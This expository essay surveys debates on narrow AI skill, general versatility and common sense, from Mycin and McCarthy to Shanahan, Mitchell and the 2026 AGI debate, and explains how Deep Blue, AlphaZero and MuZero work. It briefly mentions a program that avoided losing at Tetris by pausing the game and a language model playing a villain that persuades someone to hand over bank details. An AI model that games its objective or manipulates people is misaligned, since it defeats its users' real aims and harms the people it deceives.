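# Narrow AI Skill, General Versatility and the Role of Common Sense

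## What narrow skill, versatility and common sense mean

A computer program can be the best chess player in the world and have no other ability. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, a person had to move the pieces for it. But someone who plays chess badly can usually get through a power cut, probably without ever having had a lesson in how to do it. They check whether the neighbours' lights are off too, find a torch, keep the freezer shut and boil water on a camping stove. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since the 1950s about what separates such all-round competence from specialised skill, and whether a machine with enough specialised skill would become versatile.

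A narrow (or specialised) system can do only the one kind of task that its developers built or trained it for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives playing chess and ranking web search results as examples. General versatility is the ability to do many kinds of task, or to learn them quickly, including kinds that nobody prepared the system for. How broad a system's abilities must be to count as general is partly a matter of judgement. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, looks very narrow compared with a person, but the report counts it as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact.

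### Three things that can be general

Some of the confusion comes from using "general" for three different things. The word may describe a trained system that can already handle many kinds of task. It may describe a learning method. Most leading AI models use a neural network design called the transformer, which, as Bengio and colleagues note, brought large improvements in translation, image recognition and speech recognition. The method is very general, but a transformer trained only to transcribe speech can do nothing else. The word may also describe the range of tasks a system can learn later with a little instruction or practice. A ten-year-old who has never seen a chessboard scores zero on any chess test, but can do better after an hour's teaching.

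People often offer evidence for one of these as if it were evidence for another. If a research team uses the same learning method to train one system to play chess and another, from scratch, to play Go, the team has shown that the method is general. But the Go system still can't play chess, and the result doesn't show how fast it would learn.

### How developers train a language model

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The training software compares these predictions with what actually came next and adjusts the weights to make the right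 answer slightly more probable. After "she put the kettle on to make the", a well-trained network gives a high probability to "tea". According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts of geography by hand, and the network picks up whatever helps it predict the text.

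The model produced by this stage continues text fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a written answer to a question such as "What is 17 times 24?", perhaps with the working, and adjusts the weights so that the model learns to imitate that answer word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts of its own, and something scores the results. For this question, a simple program can check whether an attempt ends in 408. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely, regardless of how the successful ones reached the answer.

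The score can also come from which answers people prefer, and developers use this to make models more helpful and polite. Automatic checking works better for mathematics and computer code, and it has become a major part of training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), observed that models trained with automatic checking develop habits that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations, without anyone showing them how.

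A finished model also needs software around it to supply its inputs, memory and tools during a task. This software is called the harness (Bengio and colleagues call it scaffolding), and it can considerably change what the same model achieves.

### Transfer, brittleness and jagged ability

Psychologists call the effect of learning one thing on performance at another "transfer". Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as the spread of a skill to a closely related domain, such as from algebra to geometry, and far transfer as its spread to a loosely related one, such as from algebra to Chinese. They concede that the border is fuzzy, but think most cases are easy to place. In the 2-back task, a memory exercise, a person watches a series of items and reports whether each one matches the item two steps earlier. Getting better at the 3-back version through this practice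 would be near transfer, while a higher IQ score would be far transfer. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* classes better mathematics after chess lessons as far transfer too. It also describes an old theory by the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth that a skill carries over to the extent that the two domains share features, which implies that far transfer should be rare.

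These terms need care when applied to language models. It is hard to say what is "far" from the training of a model that has processed a large part of the internet, and the training text sometimes contains questions from later tests. A cleaner experiment is to train an existing model further on one subject and compare its performance on other subjects before and after.

A system is brittle if it fails sharply just outside the conditions for which developers built or trained it. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) applied the word "brittle" to expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, often as rules. His main example was Mycin, which advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, and which did about as well as experts working under the same conditions. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a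 patient's intestines, Mycin recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died from loss of fluids long before then. Mycin's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments, but did not represent illness or death. For bacteria missing from its database, the program returned "unrecognized response", which is annoying for the physician but fairly safe. The cholera advice is more worrying because it looked just like Mycin's good advice.

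An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in a system's training. The term describes the input, not how badly the system handles it, which is called brittleness. A robust system may handle such an input well. A snowstorm at night would be out of distribution for driving software trained only on clear daytime streets. A question in a language that is rare in the training text is a milder case, and language models tend to do worse on those questions too.

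A system has jagged ability when it does hard tasks well but fails at some that people find easy. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading systems in 2025 solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, but simple errors could still derail them partway through a longer project. Performance can also vary between requests that look alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the common experience of getting a correct answer to one prompt and a confident wrong answer to a similar one. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar.

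Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, reproduced the pattern in a task small enough to check completely. Small neural networks receive a series of boards, each with numbers in five slots, and predict the probability that the next board will be "low", "middling" or "high". Only the total in slot 1 matters. A low total turns a hidden switch off, a high total turns it on, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The correct probabilities are ½, ¼ and ¼ when the switch is off, and ¼, ¼ and ½ when it is on. The trained networks' average error was tiny, below 0.0003 bits. Tsiokos then built sequences in which up to eight middling boards followed the one that set the switch. On the worst of these, the predictions put about a quarter of the probability in the wrong place, as large an error as getting the switch backwards.

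Tsiokos also examined the networks' internal state. A simple statistical readout recovered the slot 1 total from it 97–98% of the time, but the totals of the other slots only 5–10% of the time. So the networks had learned, more or less, the part of the addition that the task required. As Tsiokos says, it is an open question whether anything similar explains the unevenness of large language models.

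### Common sense, and how it differs from knowing things

The person in the power cut has common sense, which *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2022) defines as the ability to put "ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" to good use in reaching the practical goals of daily life. This ability draws on commonsense knowledge, such as the facts that dead people stay dead and that you cannot pick something up unless you are near it. Some of this knowledge is about things science also explains, but it doesn't depend on science. As McCarthy pointed out, everyone knows that if a glass of water falls off a lectern, the glass will break and the water will not splash ten feet, and nobody gets this from the equations of fluid flow.

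Common sense requires both having commonsense knowledge and applying it when it matters. Brachman and Levesque distinguish it from winning a trivia game about whether a wheelbarrow outweighs a grizzly bear. Someone may know that a closed freezer stays cold for hours, yet open it every twenty minutes during a power cut to check on the ice cream.

The difficulty goes back to the start of AI research on common sense, a talk that McCarthy gave at Teddington, England, in December 1958. In the printed version, *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed a program called the advice taker, which people would improve by telling it things in sentences of formal logic, without having to know how it worked inside. McCarthy thought the learning programs of the day were far too limited. Arthur Samuel's draughts program could adjust the importance it gave to features of a position, but no scheme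 at the time could have discovered an abstract principle of the game. McCarthy defined common sense in logical terms, saying that a program has it if it "automatically deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it already has in memory and what anyone tells it.

In the worked example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport. The program has the facts that he is at the desk, that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the county. A general rule makes "at" transitive, so anyone at the desk is also at home. Other rules let someone walk between any two places in a walkable area, such as home, and let someone at the car drive between any two places in a drivable area, such as the county. The program deduces that the man can get to the airport by walking to the car and then driving. Since the airport is his goal, it instructs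 him to walk to the car.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, suggested that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. He asked why the program would not consider a taxi, how it would account for the time of the flight and, above all, how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that bear on the problem. McCarthy's tentative answer was to file facts under goals. The program would look under "wanting to be at the airport", probably find nothing, and move up to "wanting to be somewhere", where it would find the rules about walking and driving. McCarthy also explained why the program should reason instead of looking up stored answers. A list of every possible drive between *n* places in the county would have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries, or 4,950 for a hundred places, and people clearly do not memorize such lists. But the advice taker and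 its filing system were only proposals. More than sixty years later, Brachman and Levesque thought that AI research had still not dealt with how a system decides which background knowledge to use, and when.

Improvisation is finding a workable action in a situation for which no learned routine exists. Improvisation and common sense can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. Taking a coat on a cold day is common sense but involves no improvisation. A chess program improvises, in a sense, when it searches possible continuations to find a good move in a position that has never arisen before, and it needs no everyday knowledge to do so.

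The two meet when a routine breaks down. People do much of each day by rote, and Brachman and Levesque think that when something odd happens, people turn first to common sense for a quick, plausible explanation or a next step, and then to slower analysis if that fails. Their book *Machines like Us* gives the example of a self-driving car at a traffic light that is stuck on red. The car can follow lanes, avoid obstacles and calculate routes, but it sits there indefinitely. A human driver would soon work out that the light was broken, which takes common sense, and then find a way round, which may take improvisation.

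### Three separate questions

Whether narrow skill can grow into versatility, and whether it matters if it does not, depends on the answers to three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether skill in one domain spreads to others, which has been studied in chess pupils and in language models before and after training in mathematics. The second is whether a system can cope with what it has not met before. It might do so without far transfer if its training was broad enough to include something similar, so the useful tests are unfamiliar games, odd everyday questions and physical tasks in new surroundings.

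The remaining question is whether a system needs common sense to be safe. In 1983 McCarthy observed that chess programs had none, and thought it unclear whether Mycin needed any, since the physician was supposed to supply it. Brachman and Levesque believe that nobody should deploy an autonomous system without it. Designers can instead confine a system to conditions they have thought through. Makers of driverless cars do this by specifying the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions a car is designed for, which they call its operational design domain. Such a limit helps only if the system, or somebody watching it, detects when it is about to leave those conditions, and Mycin gave its advice on cholera without any warning.

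## What Shanahan and others say specialised systems lack

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London who also works at Google DeepMind, argued in *The Technological Singularity* (2015) that a machine would lack general intelligence even if engineers kept adding skills until it could play chess, drive a car, translate Portuguese, diagnose infections and do a thousand other jobs. He called such a machine a "multi-specialist".

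*Where lies the grail?* (Hasselberger and Lott, 2023) quotes the central passages of the argument. The argument is that however many skills a machine has, each covers a limited area. Because the world keeps changing, the machine eventually meets a problem outside all these areas and gets stuck. People often cope with such problems, so they must have something that a collection of skills lacks.

Shanahan said that specialised systems lack common sense and creativity. Common sense, as the book uses the term, is an understanding of how the everyday physical and social world works. Creativity is the ability to come up with new behaviour or new uses for old things, which includes improvisation. Each needs the other. Someone locked out of the house who had creativity but no common sense might think of burning down the door, while someone with only common sense would understand that the door was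 locked but not come up with a way in. One of Shanahan's examples of the two together is a New Caledonian crow that bent a wire, without training, to reach food.

An engineer could give the multi-specialist a dispatcher that passes each problem to the right specialist. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy (2017) calls this the "Big Switch" approach and reports that the field generally considers it inadequate, because people routinely combine several mental processes at once. In Hasselberger and Lott's example, even giving directions to a passer-by on a busy corner takes more than a set of separate skills. A dispatcher that could recognise that no specialist fits a problem, and then work out what to do, would already have the ability the multi-specialist lacks.

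The argument is weaker where it depends on the machine having nothing it can apply to a problem outside all its specialisms. That would be true of a chess program combined with Mycin, but a single network that has learned many tasks at once may be able to use part of what it learned from a similar task. Only experiments can show how often such a network would get stuck, since that depends on how much it transfers and how unfamiliar the problem is.

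### Shanahan's view before and after language models

By 2018 Shanahan thought, more specifically, that DQN lacked a person's understanding of objects, movements and rules about what follows what. DQN was a DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from scratch and reached human level or better in many of them. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) describes running it on *Space Invaders*, where the gunship flickered about aimlessly at the bottom of the screen for hours before the program eventually became very good. He wanted to give neural networks reusable pieces of knowledge, an idea he took from the logic-based tradition of his mentor John McCarthy. He also defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems and reach goals in a wide variety of environments, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet later emphasised how efficiently a system learns.

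At a conference in Dublin the same year, Shanahan said that AI lacked the common sense of a child, failed to grasp simple concepts such as a room, and was poor at trying out new actions. According to The Irish Times' *Machines won't be taking over yet, says leading robotics expert*, he complained of diagnostic systems that don't know what a person is and autonomous vehicles that don't know what a car is, and blamed their mistakes on this lack of understanding. This goes further than the 2015 argument because it means that a system without understanding may go wrong at its own job, as Mycin did with cholera, as well as at a new one.

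Language models don't fit this description very well, since any of them can explain at length what a person, a car or a room is. In a 2024 Santa Fe Institute podcast, *What kind of intelligence is an LLM?*, Shanahan said he was amazed at how many hard problems people could recast as predicting the next word. For example, if a text records a game by Garry Kasparov, a model that guesses the next word really well will produce a really good chess move. He also said that a model might summarise an enormous text instantly and then give an answer that no toddler would give. Shanahan said his 2015 book had been a mistake, probably as a joke about forecasting, which he went on to call "a fool's game". He did not take back the argument about multi-specialists.

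Shanahan has since concentrated on when it makes sense to use words such as "belief" and "understanding" of a machine. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reading of his earlier work that a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it is "just" a next-word predictor. He describes a series of increasingly capable systems. A bare language model does nothing on its own. A simple chatbot converses, but it can't go and look if you ask whether a nearby pot is full. Adding a camera, web access or a robot body lets a system find things out and change its behaviour accordingly, and Shanahan thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats with each addition.

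In a London talk in May 2026 (roughly transcribed in ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways*, 2026), Shanahan went through a similar exercise for "understanding". When a model reformats a bibliography and then corrects it on request, it is hard not to say that it understood. He thought looking inside the model could help to answer whether it *really* understands, and he cited research on how a model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. The method works, though schools don't teach it. He concluded that the model does understand, in a very peculiar way.

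So he no longer treats AI as plainly lacking understanding. But a peculiar method might work in ordinary cases and fail in the unusual ones that the 2015 argument was about.

### Expertise with nothing to fall back on

Writing in 2022, Brachman and Levesque saw AI's greatest successes in narrow areas such as Go, face recognition and the diagnosis of infections. They call this expertise, and they think systems that learn from huge amounts of data are just as brittle at its edges as the expert systems of the 1980s. A person whose expertise runs out can fall back on common sense, but a machine has none. This hardly matters for a program that only plays chess, because it never has to deal with anything else, but it can be fatal on a public road.

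If they are right, a larger stock of everyday facts won't fix brittleness. They compare most programs for commonsense reasoning to calculators. The user chooses the question, supplies the relevant facts and presses a button, and the program has no goals of its own that the answer could serve. They want researchers to study the user's part of this process, deciding what knowledge to use and when. They also ask whether a machine could learn to use what it already knows, and whether people could teach it common sense afterwards, as some self-help books promise to do for humans.

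The premise about expertise is less accurate than it once was, because a single language model can now draft a letter, explain a joke and repair a computer program, tasks that span more than one narrow area. A proponent of more training could also argue that a system can handle more tasks each time developers train it on its failures, and that a wide enough range would be sufficient for practical purposes.

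Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist who appeared on the Santa Fe Institute podcast with Shanahan, replies with the example of a machine that is supposed to multiply but only looks up stored answers. When it fails on 5 × 5, the developer adds 25 to the table, and when it fails on 5 × 6, the developer adds 30. Eventually the tester runs out of numbers to try, but the machine still can't multiply. Ullman admits that real training doesn't work like this, but suspects that models learn something similar, a fuzzy match to cases in their training. This can be tested, because a system that matches cases should get worse as problems become less like those in its training, while one with a general method should hold up much better. The research on 36 + 59 found a method, which counts against Ullman's suspicion, at least for small sums.

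### Is narrow skill a step towards general intelligence?

Hasselberger and Lott quote a 1958 passage in which the AI pioneers Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of the human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue succeeded at chess four decades later, but its skill was limited to that game.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, thinks such hopes depend on the false assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. This is the first of four fallacies about AI that she lists in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). If the assumption were true, every improvement in a narrow program would bring general intelligence a little closer. Mitchell repeats a comparison that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited to his brother Stuart, that this reasoning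 is like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Bundy also denies that intelligence is a single line along which AI is advancing. If systems are scored on each task, one clearly outranks another when it does at least as well on every task and better on some. If Deep Blue scores 100 at chess and 0 at cooking, while a ten-year-old scores 5 and 50, neither outranks the other. Averaging the scores would put them in order, but the order depends on the weights. If chess and cooking count equally, Deep Blue averages 50 and the child 27.5. If chess counts for a quarter, Deep Blue averages 25 and the child 38.75. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* applies this to forecasts of runaway progress, arguing that without a single ordering, there is no one quantity called intelligence that could grow exponentially.

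Work on narrow systems may still contribute to more general ones. Generality can come in degrees even if intelligence as a whole can't be ranked on a single scale. And a technique for one job may become a component of something much broader, as happened with the transformer, which its inventors first tested on translation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is sure that large "foundation" models, which are broadly trained and include language models, will be a key component of any general system. In remarks that CMSWire quotes, he leaves open whether they will be the only component, and guesses that one or two more big insights are needed. He was disagreeing with Yann LeCun, the neural network pioneer who long led AI research at Meta and who, according to Hassabis, considers such models a dead end.

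A model's progress towards general intelligence is also hard to measure. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports Mitchell's view that AI is an "alien intelligence" and that researchers lack adequate ways of measuring its cognition. She suggests adapting the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, and cites Clever Hans as a warning. This horse of the early 1900s seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. A high score on a reasoning test is good evidence of reasoning only if the tester has ruled out easier ways of getting that score.

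### Narrow machines that people trust too far

Bundy worried less about the limits of narrow machines than about people overestimating them. A person who plays world-class Go is usually clever in other ways, so people naturally assume the same of a program that beats everyone at Go. They then rely on such systems outside their areas of competence, where the systems fail. He concluded that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, and that worrying about machines that are too smart distracts from it. He wanted designers to give each system a model of its own limits, so that it could warn users when it was about to exceed them.

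Bundy thought that dumb machines normally threaten individuals rather than humanity, but he saw the Strategic Defense Initiative as a large exception. The US government proposed the system in 1983 to destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch. It would have had only seconds to act, too little time for a person to check its decision. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, and people had prevented any retaliation. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that the system would probably start the war it was meant to prevent.

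More broadly, he predicted a "zoo" of very different machines, each with abilities suited to its own task, rather than general-purpose ones. General-purpose language models don't fit that forecast, but the point about trust applies to them too, perhaps with more force. Hardly anyone would have asked Deep Blue for medical advice, but a chatbot answers medical questions as fluently as any others.

An AI system can be both too dumb and too smart. On the Santa Fe Institute podcast, Shanahan gave the example of a language model that plays a villain and persuades somebody to hand over their bank details. Whether the model has real intentions makes little difference to the victim. The model is dangerous because it is good at persuasion, regardless of what it fails to understand.

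### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego and the University of Virginia, argued that the debate about what AI lacks is largely over. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the commentary and hosts a discussion of it among philosophers.

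Chen and colleagues start from a common definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but the definition clearly includes people and excludes pocket calculators. We judge other people's intelligence from their conversation and behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should in fairness judge machines the same way. Current language models perform at a level comparable to human experts, which is more than we demand of individual people. On this definition, then, some machines are already generally intelligent.

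They answer several objections. To the objection that AI models have no model of the world, they reply that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if things were different. They compare models that set themselves no goals to the Oracle of Delphi, which also answered only when asked. They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since we would call an alien intelligent even if it only talked to us by radio. They also argue that needing far more examples than children do doesn't make models less capable, just as a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one.

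In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the inference from intelligent-seeming behaviour to intelligence. A table that listed a suitable reply to every possible conversation could in principle pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that no one could build the table, but thinks the example proves that good output does not guarantee intelligence. When a person gives a good answer, part of our evidence that they are intelligent is that we know a human brain produced it. Similarly, a glance is enough to identify an apple in a grocer's shop, but not if you know that someone has been making imitation fruit.

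This shows that behaviour isn't proof, but it shows less about the machines that exist. They cannot store every conversation, so they must produce many of their replies in some other way, and a lookup table explains less of what they do as the questions they handle become more unfamiliar. Maudlin would still want to know whether that other way resembles ours. Somebody deciding what to let a machine do may care more about whether it is reliable.

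Another commenter, Will Conner, suggests that general intelligence requires carrying knowledge across domains, forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. This is close to what Shanahan wanted in 2015, and neither the Oracle of Delphi nor the chess master is an answer to it. The length of a system's training is irrelevant if "general" describes what the system can already do, but if the word describes what it can learn when something new turns up, whether that takes one year or ten is most of what we want to know. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, raises the possibility that today's models lack some important component and make up for it with massive practice and memorisation. Such a system would look general on tasks it could practise and much less general on others.

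### Is human intelligence general?

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, but LeCun argued publicly in December 2025 that there is no such thing and that humans are highly specialised. He supported this with a calculation.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send the brain 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A yes-or-no visual task, such as "is there a cat?", assigns a yes or a no to every pattern, so the number of possible tasks is 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000. Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ connections and 32 bits are enough to describe each one. A brain then takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits to describe, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains, which can perform at most that many tasks. The exponent for possible tasks has more than 300,000 digits, while the exponent for brains has 16. Human brains can therefore do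 only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible visual tasks.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that no finite system can be good at everything, but that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that people had invented chess at all. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, but maintained that a method which works in principle may be hopelessly inefficient in practice.

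The calculation is sound, but nearly all the tasks it counts amount to producing random lists of yeses and noes, which nobody would want a brain to do. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that people cannot learn to do everything that is physically possible, but their ability to learn and to solve new problems is still immensely more general than Deep Blue's. LeCun is right that "general" always means general over some range of tasks, and in practice people choose a range that suits people. That is a reason to state the range, but it doesn't make a ten-year-old as specialised as a chess program.

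### Knowing what matters

Hasselberger and Lott agree with Shanahan that common sense and creativity are essential, but they think he and most AI researchers describe them too thinly. They imagine someone who makes excellent omelettes but keeps making them while the fire alarm sounds and the house burns down. He may know perfectly well how fire behaves, but he is mistaken about what matters at that moment. If common sense is only an understanding of how the physical and social world works, he could still have plenty of it.

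They therefore distinguish completing a task efficiently from engaging in an activity intelligently, which includes judging when, where, how and why to do it, given everything else going on. A Go program could play superbly while the building around it burned. They also cite a program that learned to avoid losing at the video game *Tetris* by pausing it. The account of creativity needs the same correction, because Shanahan's crow invented a new means to a fixed end, while people are also inventive about ends. People hosting a party, for example, have no precise specification of a good one, and part of hosting well is working out what would make this party good for these guests. On this account, common sense is continuous with wisdom, and a machine cannot acquire human-level intelligence first and receive its values afterwards, because judging what is worth doing is part of being intelligent.

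A designer might reply that the fire is one more consideration, and that a system with a broader goal, such as keeping people safe, would abandon the omelette. That works for fires, but Hasselberger and Lott would point to other interruptions, such as a friend arriving in tears or the police knocking, and say that the list has no end. An endless list doesn't prove that a machine can't learn to handle such interruptions, as people evidently do without memorising them all. Hasselberger and Lott take no position on whether a machine could.

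They are less clear about how much of a human life the machine would need. They say they don't mind what it is made of or how it works, yet they explain human judgement by how each activity fits into a person's whole life, including friendships and long-term projects. A machine with no such life might still turn off the stove at the right moment every time, which would be enough for safety even if one preferred not to call it wisdom.

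### What evidence would count

Some of these disagreements are partly about words, but each position leads to expectations that observation could support or undermine.

| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A collection of skills gets stuck without common sense and creativity (Shanahan) | Systems with very many skills keep failing at unfamiliar practical problems that untrained people solve | Systems that do badly on everyday reasoning still cope with problems unlike any in their training |
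| Expertise is brittle without common sense (Brachman and Levesque) | Failures persist just beyond the training conditions, however much data developers add | More specialised training also removes failures in kinds of situation that it did not include |
| Narrow and general intelligence do not lie on one continuum (Mitchell) | Large gains in one field leave unrelated abilities unchanged | Training in one narrow field reliably improves performance in unrelated ones |
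| The main danger is narrow machines that people trust too far (Bundy) | Most serious harm occurs when people rely on systems outside their competence | Most serious harm comes from systems doing competently what they were built or told to do |
| Current models are generally intelligent (Chen and colleagues) | Models match people on almost all cognitive tasks, including newly invented ones | People quickly learn many ordinary cognitive tasks that models still fail after similar practice |
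| Human intelligence is itself specialised (LeCun) | People learn very poorly when a task lacks the regularities of the world they know | People learn such tasks about as easily as familiar ones |
| Common sense includes judging what matters (Hasselberger and Lott) | Systems that predict consequences correctly still carry on with a task they should drop | Better prediction alone leads systems to change course at the right moment |

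## Chess and Go programs

Between 1997 and 2019, the leading game-playing programs came to rely far less on their designers' knowledge of the game. IBM's engineers built chess knowledge into Deep Blue by hand. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules, and its successor MuZero had to learn even those from experience. The method for building these programs therefore became much more general, but each finished program still played only one game. Later work on Go showed that such a program could be far stronger than any human and still lose to a trick that most amateurs would recognize.

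### Deep Blue

No computer can follow every possible line of chess to the end of the game. Deep Blue looked a limited number of moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move. Suppose the program has two possible moves, and positive scores are good for it. After move A, the opponent's replies lead to scores of 0 and +1. The opponent would choose 0, so A is worth 0. After move B, the first reply the program examines leads to −2. B is therefore worth −2 at most, and the program can drop it without examining the other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, greatly reduces the work without changing which move the program chooses.

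The scores came from an evaluation function, a formula that adds up features of the position:

score = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + *w*₃*φ*₃ + …

Each *φ* measures one feature, such as the number of extra pawns or the safety of the king, and each *w* is that feature's weight. If an extra pawn counts for 1 and an exposed king for −0.6, a side with both is 0.4 ahead. Deep Blue's designers took features from chess books, added others to deal with known weaknesses of chess computers, and built the function into 480 special chips. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second.

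Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996. He won the first game of the rematch in New York in May 1997, but Deep Blue won the second. The next three games were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match 3½ to 2½.

Deep Blue's search method was fairly general. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) notes that the best programs for shogi, or Japanese chess, used a similar one. But Deep Blue's features, weights and chips were useless for anything except chess. A Go program needed a new evaluation function, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that nobody managed to write a good one by hand.

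### AlphaZero

AlphaZero replaces the handmade formula with a neural network:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

Here *s* is the position, **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and *v* is the expected result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The probabilities are a first guess about which moves are worth considering.

The program then checks this guess by searching. For every move it plays in training, it runs 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move along the line. At each step on the way down, the simulation takes the move *a* with the highest value of

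*Q*(*a*) + *C* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average result so far of simulations that took move *a*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have already taken it, and *N* is the total for all moves from that position. *C* sets the weight given to exploration. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives *C* as 1.25 + ln((*N* + 19,653) / 19,652), with the same constants as AlphaZero, so it rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

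For example, a program might have run 100 simulations from a position with two legal moves. The first move has had 80 of them, with an average result of 0.60 and a network probability of 0.7. Adding its bonus of 0.11 gives a total of 0.71. The second has had 20, with an average of 0.55 and a probability of 0.3, and its bonus of 0.18 brings its total to 0.73. The next simulation therefore goes to the second move, which has a slightly lower average but a larger bonus because the program has examined it much less. That bonus shrinks as the move gets more simulations, so if its results stay worse, the search will return to the first move.

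The averaging also suits a neural network, whose evaluations of positions are sometimes badly wrong. Silver and colleagues point out that Deep Blue's kind of search carries the largest errors through to the choice of move, while averaging cancels many of them out.

AlphaZero learns entirely from games against itself, called self-play:

1. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are close to random.
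2. For each move, the program runs its simulations and then picks a move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that took it. Some added noise makes it try unusual moves as well.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result. The program stores each position with the proportions from the search, written **π**, and the result for the player to move, written *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1.
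4. The training software adjusts the network's weights to bring **p** closer to **π** and *v* closer to *z*. The program goes on playing with the updated network, whose better guesses lead to better searches.

The adjustment in the last step reduces a quantity called the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network predicted 0.4 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The second term is a sum over all moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. If the search divided its simulations 80 to 20 and the network had guessed 70 to 30, the term is 0.526; a guess of 80 to 20 would have given 0.500. The last term, in which *θ* stands for all the network's weights and *c* is a small constant, discourages very large weights.

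Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero, trained on thousands of specialised chips, passed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but its neural network directed the search to the promising ones. In shogi, AlphaZero beat the champion program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and in Go it won 60 of 100 games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

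### MuZero

During its search, AlphaZero needs a perfect simulator of the game to compute the position after each move, rule out illegal moves and detect when the game is over. Few practical problems have such a simulator, so Schrittwieser and colleagues designed MuZero to learn a substitute from experience.

MuZero has three learned functions. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third gives move probabilities and an expected result for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a position. The search works almost as it does in AlphaZero, except that it goes from one hidden state to the next instead of from position to position.

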